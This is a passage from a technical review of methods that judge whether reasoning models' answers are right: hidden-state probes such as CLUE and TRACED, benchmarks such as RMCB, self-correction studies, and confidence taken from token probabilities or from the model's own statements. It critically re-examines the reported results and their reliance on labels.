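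The trace is closer to the successes exactly when the right-hand side is positive. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, plus a constant, so in one layer CLUE is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the averages. Combining distances from many layers changes the rule slightly, but its information about right and wrong still comes from labels.

CLUE's best-known result is on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 64 solutions to each problem. Taking the most common answer among all 64 got 17 problems right (56.7%), and taking it among only the 16 solutions closest to the average successful solution got 21 right (70.0%). Only 23 problems had a correct solution among the 64, so the method gained four problems out of a possible six, but 30 problems is a tiny sample.

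The gains were smaller with better models. On AIME 2024, the same procedure left Polaris-4B's accuracy at 80.0% and solved one more problem with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the procedure raised Polaris-4B's accuracy from 56.6% to 59.6%. Simply taking the solution closest to the average success gave 52.5%, worse than the ordinary vote.

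When judging single solutions, CLUE was correct on 80.9% of the small model's attempts at AIME 2024. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, was correct on 58.6% when it saw only the text after the reasoning and 47.5% when it saw the whole trace. For Polaris-4B, CLUE's accuracy was 81.1%, but it caught only about half of the wrong solutions. About 79% of that model's solutions were right, so accepting all of them would have been nearly as accurate.

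The method was weaker outside mathematics. Liang and colleagues computed new averages from 5,000 questions in WebInstruct-verified, which covers physics, law, finance and the humanities, and tested the method on 1,000 others. Accuracy was about 60% for both models. The results list counts of 1,263 and 2,737 for the smaller model, which appear to be the numbers of right and wrong solutions. If so, giving every solution the more common verdict would have scored 68%. A later version of the paper, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026), describes verification more narrowly, in tasks with a reliable signal of success or failure, such as a deterministic checker.

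Liang and colleagues also found that CLUE worked better on models trained by reinforcement learning than on models trained to imitate good solutions. They suggest this is because imitation training includes no examples of failure. That is plausible, but five of the six models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and probes often worked well on them. Perhaps both kinds of model contain information about whether an answer is correct, and CLUE's two averages are too crude to extract it.

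### Labels inside a geometric score

*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACED, a method whose use of labels is easier to overlook. It is based on the idea that sound reasoning progresses steadily while faulty reasoning stalls and turns back. TRACED follows the last layer's hidden state token by token through the trace and measures how far this trajectory gets and how sharply it bends.

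Before measuring anything, TRACED rescales the hidden states so that directions count in proportion to their effect on the model's choice of the next token. It then finds the directions that best distinguish right traces from wrong ones. Let $C^+$ be the covariance matrix of the token-to-token steps, averaged over traces marked right, and $C^-$ the same for traces marked wrong. The method computes

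$$S = C^+ - \lambda C^-$$

where $\lambda$ puts the two matrices on the same scale, and keeps the eight leading eigenvectors of $S$. These are directions in which right traces vary a lot compared with wrong ones. All later measurements use only a trace's coordinates $z_t$ in these eight directions. For a trace of $T$ tokens, displacement is

$$M = \frac{1}{T}\,\|z_T - z_0\|$$

and curvature $K$ is the average over the trace of

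$$\kappa_t = \frac{\sqrt{\|v_t\|^2\|a_t\|^2 - (v_t \cdot a_t)^2}}{\|v_t\|^3}$$

where $v_t$ is a step and $a_t$ is the change from that step to the next. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A trajectory that moves in a straight line has zero curvature. Finally, TRACED fits one bell-shaped distribution to the values of $M$ and $K$ for right traces and another to those for wrong traces, and uses Bayes' theorem to decide which a new trace fits better.

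The method therefore uses labels twice, to choose the directions and to estimate the two distributions. Jiang and colleagues describe the directions as "label-calibrated" and report that about 400 reference traces are enough. On DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, measuring displacement and curvature without these directions lowered AUPR only slightly, from 0.661 to 0.624 on GPQA and from 0.828 to 0.813 on GSM8K. This version still used labelled traces for the two distributions.

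On the same model, TRACED and an ordinary linear probe trained on the same labels had nearly equal AUROCs on GSM8K (0.806 for TRACED and 0.800 for the probe) and MATH (0.749 and 0.747). TRACED did better on GPQA, with 0.830 against 0.759, but with Qwen3-4B-Thinking the probe did better on GPQA, with 0.760 against 0.705. Some of these tests may have been very small, since all seven rival methods' AUROCs for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GPQA are exact multiples of 0.02, as one would expect with five right answers and five wrong ones. TRACED also usually did better than the label-free methods, but it had the advantage of learning from labels.

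### Predicting success from the question alone

Some probes predict whether a model will answer correctly before it has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, take the model's hidden state at the end of the question. They average this state separately over questions the model went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, then score a new question by its position along the line between the two averages. This method is the single-layer version of CLUE, applied to a question instead of a trace.

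In tests on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probe, trained on general trivia, ranked questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals better than the model's stated confidence did, and better than a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text. Its advantage over the better of these two was 5 to 18 AUROC points on cities and 10 to 22 on birth years. Training on as few as 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and training on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of 48,540.

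On GSM8K, the probe trained on trivia performed close to chance, no matter how much trivia it was trained on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the models represent factual and arithmetical correctness differently. A simpler explanation may be that a model either knows a birth year or doesn't, whereas its success on a word problem also depends on steps it hasn't worked through yet.

A question-only score can only detect hard questions, so it can't help choose between several answers to the same question or detect the model's mistakes on easy questions.

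### A test on unfamiliar datasets

RMCB, a benchmark built by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, is the broadest test of trained classifiers on reasoning models. It contains 347,496 traces from six open models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters. The training questions come from ten datasets, 1,000 from each, and the test questions come from six others. Each specialist field has different datasets for training and testing. In medicine, for example, the classifiers train on MedQA and are tested on MedMCQA, and in mathematics they train on GSM8K and are tested on MATH.

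The table shows the main results. AUROC and ECE are averages over the six test datasets and then over the six models.

| Method | Input | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text encoder that also models the chunks | Text of the trace | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Hidden states of the chunks | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Convolutional network | Hidden states of the chunks | 0.653 | 0.165 |
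| Convolutional network | Statistics of token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Model's stated confidence | Text of the model's own estimate | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Zhang and colleagues' probe | Hidden state of one chunk | 0.598 | 0.197 |

Different methods achieve the best AUROC, 0.672, and the best ECE, 0.148, but the better-calibrated text encoder's AUROC is only 0.002 lower, a difference far smaller than the variation between models. The table therefore gives little support to Khanmohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that there is a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration.

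More importantly, all the scores are low. Even at the best AUROC, a wrong answer outscores a right one about a third of the time. At its usual threshold, the method with this AUROC caught only 29% of wrong answers on average. More elaborate networks did not help much. A graph network with detailed information about how chunks relate reached 0.656, compared with 0.653 for the simple convolutional network, and had slightly worse calibration. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, almost every method had a nearly flat calibration curve, so answers with high scores were right barely more often than answers with low ones.

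### Why results within one dataset look better

Zhang and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC above 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH but averaged 0.598 on RMCB. Differences in the task explain part of the gap. RMCB uses the probe as a stopping rule and takes the score of the first chunk that passes the threshold, even if the model later changes its answer. Its traces also stop at 4,096 tokens, which is short for these models, and most of its questions are not mathematical.

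The rest of the gap probably arises because the training and test questions come from one source, so they share topics, formats and typical mistakes. A classifier can use any of these that correlate with correctness in that dataset, and doing so raises its score on held-out questions from the same dataset.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) describes a linear probe on one layer that learned to pick the right ending from a list in HellaSwag, a set of everyday scenarios. The probe was right on 86.4% of new HellaSwag items but averaged 45.6% on seven other reasoning benchmarks. On MMLU, which has four options per question, it scored 27.1%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

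The paper also shows that a probe can pick up how an answer is worded. A separate regression on the hidden state that the probe used recovered about 9% of the variation in wording, and 19% when it used the average of the states of all the answer's tokens. These are modest amounts, but in a badly constructed dataset, wording can be very informative about whether an answer is correct. Choosing the shortest answer, without using a model, was right on 88.8% of the items built from TriviaQA and 95.9% of those from HaluEval, a set of true and false statements. The paper excludes both for this reason. A detector with 90% accuracy on either might have learned only that false answers tend to be longer.

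These experiments concern a choice between ready-made answers, whose authors may have written the right and wrong ones differently. A reasoning model writes both its right and wrong answers itself, so their length and style may reveal less about which are right. But a test on only one dataset can't show whether they do. A useful precaution is to report the result of any probe alongside those of the simplest baselines, such as judging by answer length or always giving the same verdict.

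### Whether the classifiers detect self-knowledge

The probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* might be detecting hard questions and implausible answers, rather than the self-knowledge the title implies. Another capable model could detect those equally well from the text. The difference matters to users of closed models, who can't run a probe but can show the text to a second model.

There is some evidence that hidden states contain more information than appears in the model's answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two linear classifiers, one trained to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model across two model families and several benchmarks. However, it was trained on labelled questions from each benchmark, so part of its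 advantage may come from the benchmark rather than from knowledge in the model.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested self-knowledge more directly in *Generalized Correctness Models*. If a model has private information about its own correctness, it should predict its own successes better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%.

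To remove that advantage, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers and had each model predict success from the question alone. The two models were then about equally good at predicting Qwen's successes, and also at predicting Llama's. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness. But the accuracies they quote for this comparison are 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen, and always predicting success would have been at least as accurate, so the tie is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

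Their other experiments are more convincing. They trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Its AUROC for Qwen3-8B's own answers was 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. The shared predictor was trained on about eight times as many examples, which could explain its lead. But it also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, scoring 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model. Evidently most of what a predictor needs to learn is common to many models.

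Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see what the predictors relied on. Accuracy fell when they replaced the full response with just the chosen option, and fell again when they removed the option too. So both the wording of a response and the predictor's own knowledge of the subject helped. Wording may be a legitimate clue, because a model that writes "I believe the answer is 4" may be less sure than one that writes "4".

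The shared predictor ranked answers on a new dataset, TriviaQA, as well as a predictor trained on that dataset, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other predictor. Adjusting its scores with labels for 5% of the new data, roughly 700 answers, reduced the error to 0.031. A small labelled sample from a new setting can therefore correct a predictor's calibration, provided that it still ranks answers well there.

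Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about self-knowledge, because their question-only probe transferred better than a classifier without access to the model. But that classifier was simple and worked from a fixed summary of the question, while Xiao and colleagues' outside observer was a language model with at least 70 billion parameters, which could estimate how hard a question was. Both results could be right if difficulty is easy to read from hidden states but a strong observer can work it out without them.

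A better control would be a probe on a second model's hidden states. CLUE tests something similar by having one model process another's traces. The hidden states of the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-7B's answers on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 80.0%, while DeepSeek-7B's own hidden states did no better than a vote. The difference is a single problem, but it goes against the self-knowledge theory. The success of the text encoders in RMCB, which don't use the reasoning model's hidden states, also goes against it. These results concern what a classifier can extract, and a model might still have private knowledge that none of the methods can extract.

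### Correct answers hidden in self-correction

A model that can recognise its errors should also be able to correct them. Early papers reported large gains from asking a language model to review its answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the current answer was right, the program kept it, and otherwise it asked for another attempt. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this help, allowing up to two rounds of revision:

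| Model and dataset | First answer | Labels decide when to stop | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With labels, accuracy can't fall, because the program prevents the model from changing right answers. Accuracy will usually rise even if reviewing its answers doesn't help the model. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. If the program replaced each wrong answer with another option at random, trying at most twice, it would correct half of the errors. GPT-3.5 would go from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table, and GPT-4 would go from 82.0% to 91.0%, better than its actual 85.5%. The gain on this dataset is therefore not evidence of self-correction.

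Without labels, the models had to decide whether to keep an answer. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. The evidence is less clear for the strongest model they tested. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0% after two rounds, depending on the wording of the request. With 200 questions, this is a difference of one to three answers.

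*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) asserts the opposite of this conclusion in its title, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) is about what it calls a "blind spot" in self-correction. Reasoning models have also changed the question, since they routinely revise their answers within a single trace. In Zhang and colleagues' stopping experiment, accuracy was 88.6% whether the model stopped at the first answer that passed the probe's threshold of 0.9 or carried on. The extra checking brought no net gain, but unlike GPT-3.5's reviews it did no net harm either. The probe determines when to stop, as the correct answers did in RCI and Reflexion. It doesn't require the correct answer to the question at hand because it was trained on the answers to up to a thousand others.

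## Confidence taken from output probabilities and from the model's own statements

A model computes token probabilities to generate text, so a confidence score based on them takes almost no extra computation and needs no trained classifier. Closed models often don't expose these probabilities, but anyone can prompt a model to state its confidence. The drawback of both approaches is that the confidence comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

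### Three scores from token probabilities

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to vocabulary token $v$ at position $t$, and let $y_t$ be the token it writes there. For a text of $T$ tokens, the usual scores are

$$\text{MaxProb} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max_v p_t(v)$$

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log p_t(y_t)\Bigr)$$

$$\text{Entropy} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

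High MaxProb, low perplexity and low entropy all indicate confidence. A perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Only perplexity depends on which tokens the model wrote.

Suppose that someone asks when the Titanic sank, and the model writes "It sank in 1912". To keep the sums short, at most two tokens are possible at each position:

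| Token written | Probability | Alternative | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | The | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| sank | 0.8 | went | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| in | 1.0 | none | – | 0 |
| 1912 | 0.9 | 1913 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

MaxProb is 0.80, perplexity is 1.29 and mean entropy is 0.38. The year accounts for only about a fifth of the total entropy, and the rest comes from wording choices that don't affect whether the answer is right. All three scores therefore measure the model's confidence in its wording, which depends only partly on the facts.

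In such a short answer, doubt about the year noticeably changes all three measures. If the model were evenly split between 1912 and 1913, MaxProb would fall to 0.70, perplexity would rise to 1.50 and entropy to 0.47. But in a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, the same change at one token would raise mean entropy by less than 0.00004.

The probabilities of the final answer's tokens alone are a poor measure of the model's confidence, because the trace has usually stated the answer by then and the model is almost certain to repeat it. Uncertainty in a long trace usually affects more than one token. A model that is unsure of a result may try other methods or check its steps, which can change the average probability over the whole trace.

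### How well the scores work on reasoning models

Bi and colleagues used all three scores as baselines for their own score, which includes entropy as a term. The table shows the AUROC of mean entropy for four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. TheoremQA contains university-level mathematics, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TheoremQA |
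|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

MaxProb and perplexity have AUROCs within 0.02 of entropy's in every case, so the choice among the three hardly matters. A random score has an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54 in the same experiments, so entropy did little or no better than guessing on TheoremQA for three of the four models.

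On GSM8K, entropy gets worse as the models get better. One likely reason is that better models make different mistakes. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so it depends on what kinds of wrong answers there are. Suppose that a model makes 100 errors. In 80 of them it was uncertain, and entropy separates these from right answers with an AUROC of 0.8. In the other 20 it was as confident as when it is right, so the AUROC for these is 0.5. The overall AUROC is

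$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$$

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 of them uncertain and 20 confident. A better model that avoids 75 of the uncertain errors but still makes the 20 confident ones has a lower AUROC, 0.56. The figures for GSM8K are similar. The false positive rates imply that the 1.5-billion-parameter model got about 295 of the 1,319 problems wrong and the 14-billion-parameter model about 84.

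But a better model doesn't always have a weaker signal. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, entropy worked best for the largest of the four models. Perhaps a small model has high entropy on most factual questions, including those it answers correctly, while a larger one has high entropy mainly on facts it hasn't learned. Even on GSM8K, QwQ-32B made fewer errors than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (about 47 versus about 77) but had a higher AUROC (0.67 versus 0.55). With so few errors, the difference is only suggestive.

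Training may also make output probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025), reviewing earlier work, notes that token probabilities can be well calibrated after pretraining but become poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the reward is not a proper scoring rule. A model maximises its score under a proper scoring rule by giving the true probabilities. Pretraining uses such a rule, so if one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%, the model does best by giving them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Under a reward for correct answers, a model that sampled the two answers in those proportions would be right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, whereas one that always gave the first answer would be right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards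 1, and the output probabilities no longer reflect the 30% chance of error.

### The least confident stretch of a trace

If averaging hides the important tokens, an obvious remedy is to look for the worst part of the trace. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the confidence at a position as the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens there:

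$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t(j)$$

This is high when the model is confident because all but the first of these tokens then have tiny probabilities. With $k = 2$, it is 0.69 at the word "It" in the example above and 1.20 at "1912". The method, DeepConf, then works as follows:

1. Average $C_t$ over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens.
2. Score the trace by its lowest window, by the average of its lowest tenth of windows, or simply by its last 2,048 tokens.
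3. For each question, keep the tenth of the traces with the highest scores and let them vote on the answer, with more weight for the more confident ones.

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per problem with five open models and repeatedly drew samples of 512 from them. Since the method compares traces for the same problem, it can't succeed merely by detecting hard problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over 23 combinations of model and dataset.

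| How the traces were selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection, plain vote | 83.0% |
| Top tenth by confidence in the first tenth of the trace | 81.9% |
| Top tenth by average over the whole trace | 83.9% |
| Top tenth by average of the lowest tenth of windows | 84.0% |
| Top tenth by lowest window | 84.4% |
| Top tenth by last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

Confidence therefore contains some information about which traces are right, mostly in the later parts of the trace. But the whole-trace average does nearly as well as the lowest window, so dilution seems to matter less than the argument about 10,000 tokens implies. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) also scores a trace by its least probable tokens, and similarly reports that using the full-trace average instead barely changed its rankings (the correlation was 0.983).

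Individual results vary widely around these averages. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition from 69.6% to 83.9%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 82.6% to 75.7%. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the changes are about four problems gained and two lost. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question instead of 512 and found that scores of this kind barely changed the result of the vote unless 90% of the traces were discarded.

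The abstract of *Deep Think with Confidence* describes the method as requiring no "hyperparameter tuning", but its appendix compares several settings by their accuracy on the test benchmarks. Windows of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens gave average accuracies of 83.5%, 84.0% and 84.4%, and the main experiments use 2,048. The method can also stop generating traces once a set share of the vote agrees. Fu and colleagues recommend 95% because it gave the best balance of accuracy and computation on AIME 2024, one of the test sets. A user who adopts these defaults is relying on the labels used to choose them, and may still need to change the settings. For example, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) shortens the window to 64 tokens for problems that need less reasoning.

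The share of traces to keep is harder to set, because keeping fewer can help one model and hurt another, and users can't tell from the confidence scores which model will benefit. On AIME 2025, with the lowest-window score, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy rose steadily as fewer traces were kept, reaching 87.4% with one tenth. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 82.7% with nine tenths kept to 77.9% with one tenth.

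DeepConf can save computation with a threshold that needs no labels. It completes 16 traces for a question, sets the threshold from their confidence scores, and abandons any later trace that falls below it. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this and the agreement rule together reduced the number of tokens by 85%, with accuracy of 97.9% compared with 97.1% for the plain vote. But because the threshold is relative, it selects the most confident traces for a question even when all of them are wrong, so a user can't rely on it to decide whether to accept the answer.

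### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for an answer and a percentage. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used another method, called P(True). It showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of the token "True" as the score. This puts the model's uncertainty into a single token, which avoids dilution, but it requires access to token probabilities. It also works poorly for reasoning models, because a model that reasons before it replies will usually have reached a verdict in its trace, and the probability of "True" will then be close to 0 or 1.

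Most studies of reasoning models therefore use stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary versions of the same models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and chose one of ten confidence ranges for each answer, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the results for QwQ-32B and Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on all six datasets, so one set is probably a copying error. Without that set, the count would be 27 of 30.

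On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although the two were almost equally accurate. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct placed more than 80% of its answers in two confidence ranges, around 85% and 95%. A reasoning model can also have better confidence scores while being less accurate. GLM-Z1 answered 57% of the NonambigQA questions correctly, compared with 64% for its non-reasoning counterpart, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.64.

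To find out why reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and asked for its confidence again:

| Trace on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without reasoning about its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

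Exploring alternatives matters most, which makes sense because a plausible rival answer is a good reason to be less sure of the first one. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident, but its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, since most answers given 95% confidence were right and most given 65% were wrong.

### Why other studies find overconfidence

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five datasets, and found that the models often stated a confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. This is compatible with the results of Yoon and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. Mei and colleagues tested no ordinary models, and a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart and still be overconfident. On NonambigQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's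 ECE was 0.195, which is poor but better than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 0.297. Yoon and colleagues also note that their reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

The studies seem to disagree more about longer reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues interrupted traces at ten successive points, calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on. Adding the word "Wait" to make the models continue after they would have stopped brought no reliable further gain. Mei and colleagues varied how much reasoning Claude and o3-mini could do. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and reduced ECE by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks factual questions, accuracy hardly rose and calibration got worse.

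Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets consistently harmed calibration. The models had to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. The reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, while a system that could search for evidence was right 89.3% of the time. The experts' conclusions are a matter of record, so a model that doesn't know them can't work them out by thinking for longer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests that calibration worsens because longer reasoning makes a trace more internally consistent, and the model then reports more confidence.

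More reasoning probably improves calibration when it uncovers new alternatives or leads to more correct answers, and worsens it when it only adds arguments for an answer the model has already chosen. The type of question alone doesn't determine which happens, because TriviaQA also tests factual recall, and calibration on it improved during the trace.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so calibration error equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. The models therefore became more confident in wrong answers, but if their confidence in right answers rose equally, the ranking of answers by confidence would not get worse.

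Having a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the trace improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

More recent models still give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models of the previous generation. The paper interprets these scores as calibration, but they also depend on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

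### Ranking by stated confidence

For deciding which answers to review, ranking matters more than calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested a single stated confidence from three open reasoning models. Average AUROC was 0.79 on the mathematics, engineering and business questions of MMLU-Pro, 0.69 on GSM8K, 0.64 on history and 0.57 on law. On AIME, AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.85 across models, but that test has only 60 problems, and the strongest models get few wrong. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' confidence ranked answers little better than chance on SuperGPQA's non-mathematical questions, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.59.

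The wording of the request also affects the ranking. In mathematics, asking for a confidence score gave an AUROC of 0.73, while asking the model to reflect on its certainty gave 0.69. In the humanities, the second request did better, with 0.71 against 0.70. Finding the best wording for a new subject would require labels, though these differences are small.

Rejecting answers whose stated confidence falls below an ordinary threshold can miss most wrong answers. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' benchmark, this method rejected only 14% of them, because the models rarely reported confidence below the threshold.

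### Where labels enter

One way to improve stated confidence is to reward the model for it during training. Let $c$ be the confidence that the model states and $z$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If training subtracts a penalty of $(c - z)^2$ from the reward, and the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

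This is smallest when $c = q$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. But computing the penalty requires $z$, which is a ground-truth label.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that this training is also difficult in practice because models begin it with their stated confidence concentrated in a narrow range. A model that nearly always states 95% will seldom state 40%, so training has few chances to reward the lower figure. The paper's method, CalibSFT, trains the model to use a wider range before this training begins, with targets derived from the model's own sampled answers. CalibSFT improved both calibration and ranking in tests on 16 benchmarks.

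The table shows which of the five stages use labels.

| Stage | MaxProb, perplexity, entropy | Least confident stretch | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No | No | Yes, if correctness rewards shaped it |
| Direction and settings | No, if the user assumes that confidence means "right" | Yes, for the recommended settings | Yes, if results guided the wording |
| Threshold | Yes | Not for choosing among traces, but yes for accepting an answer | Not if the user takes the percentage at face value |
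| Choice among methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Where the table lists training as using no labels, this applies only to the score. Many reasoning models were trained to reason using rewards for correct answers, so labels have already influenced the probabilities and statements they produce.

### Confident errors

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) has a clear example of the problem. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol answered 123 questions and stated a confidence of at least 90% for 118 of them. Its average confidence in these 118 answers was 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right. The other five answers included four errors. A reviewer who checked everything below 90% would therefore do very little work but would catch only 4 of the 26 errors. A higher threshold would not help much, because the stated percentages are already so close to 100.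 (Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of percentages and was closer to calibrated.)

Token probabilities have the same limitation. On GSM8K, an entropy threshold that accepted 95% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's right answers also accepted about 72 of its 84 wrong ones.

A wrong answer can look confident. Suppose a question asks for the original price of a shirt that costs £40 after a 20% discount. A model that adds 20% to £40 will answer £48, although the right answer is £50. Its arithmetic is correct and its wording may be fluent. Each token probability is conditional on the text so far, including the mistake, so everything after the mistake can be highly probable. Only the step where the model chose the wrong method could have a low probability, and if the model gave that step 0.95, any score based on these probabilities will show little sign of the mistake. Stated confidence can fail for the same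 reason, since a model that rereads its trace will find the steps consistent with one another.

A threshold can only separate answers that have different scores. If 5% of the answers with the highest score are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate of the accepted answers below 5% unless it rejects every answer. The top group can be free of errors, and in *Calibrated Evidence Inference* the most confident 35% of answers (about 426) contained none. But establishing this required labels, and zero errors in a sample of that size is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.7%.

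Selecting traces more strictly by confidence can lower accuracy. On the 30 problems of HMMT 2025, a plain vote among GPT-OSS-120B's traces was right 92.9% of the time. When only the 10% of traces with the highest average confidence voted, accuracy fell to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to cases where confidence is concentrated on a wrong answer. A second model's probabilities may help in these cases, because the second model may give a low probability to a step that the first model gave a high one.

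## Agreement between repeated answers and between models

A reasoning model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so ten runs on the same question produce ten different traces and sometimes several different answers. An answer that nine of the ten traces reach seems more likely to be correct than one that only four reach. A user can also check how many different models give the same answer.

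### Voting among repeated answers

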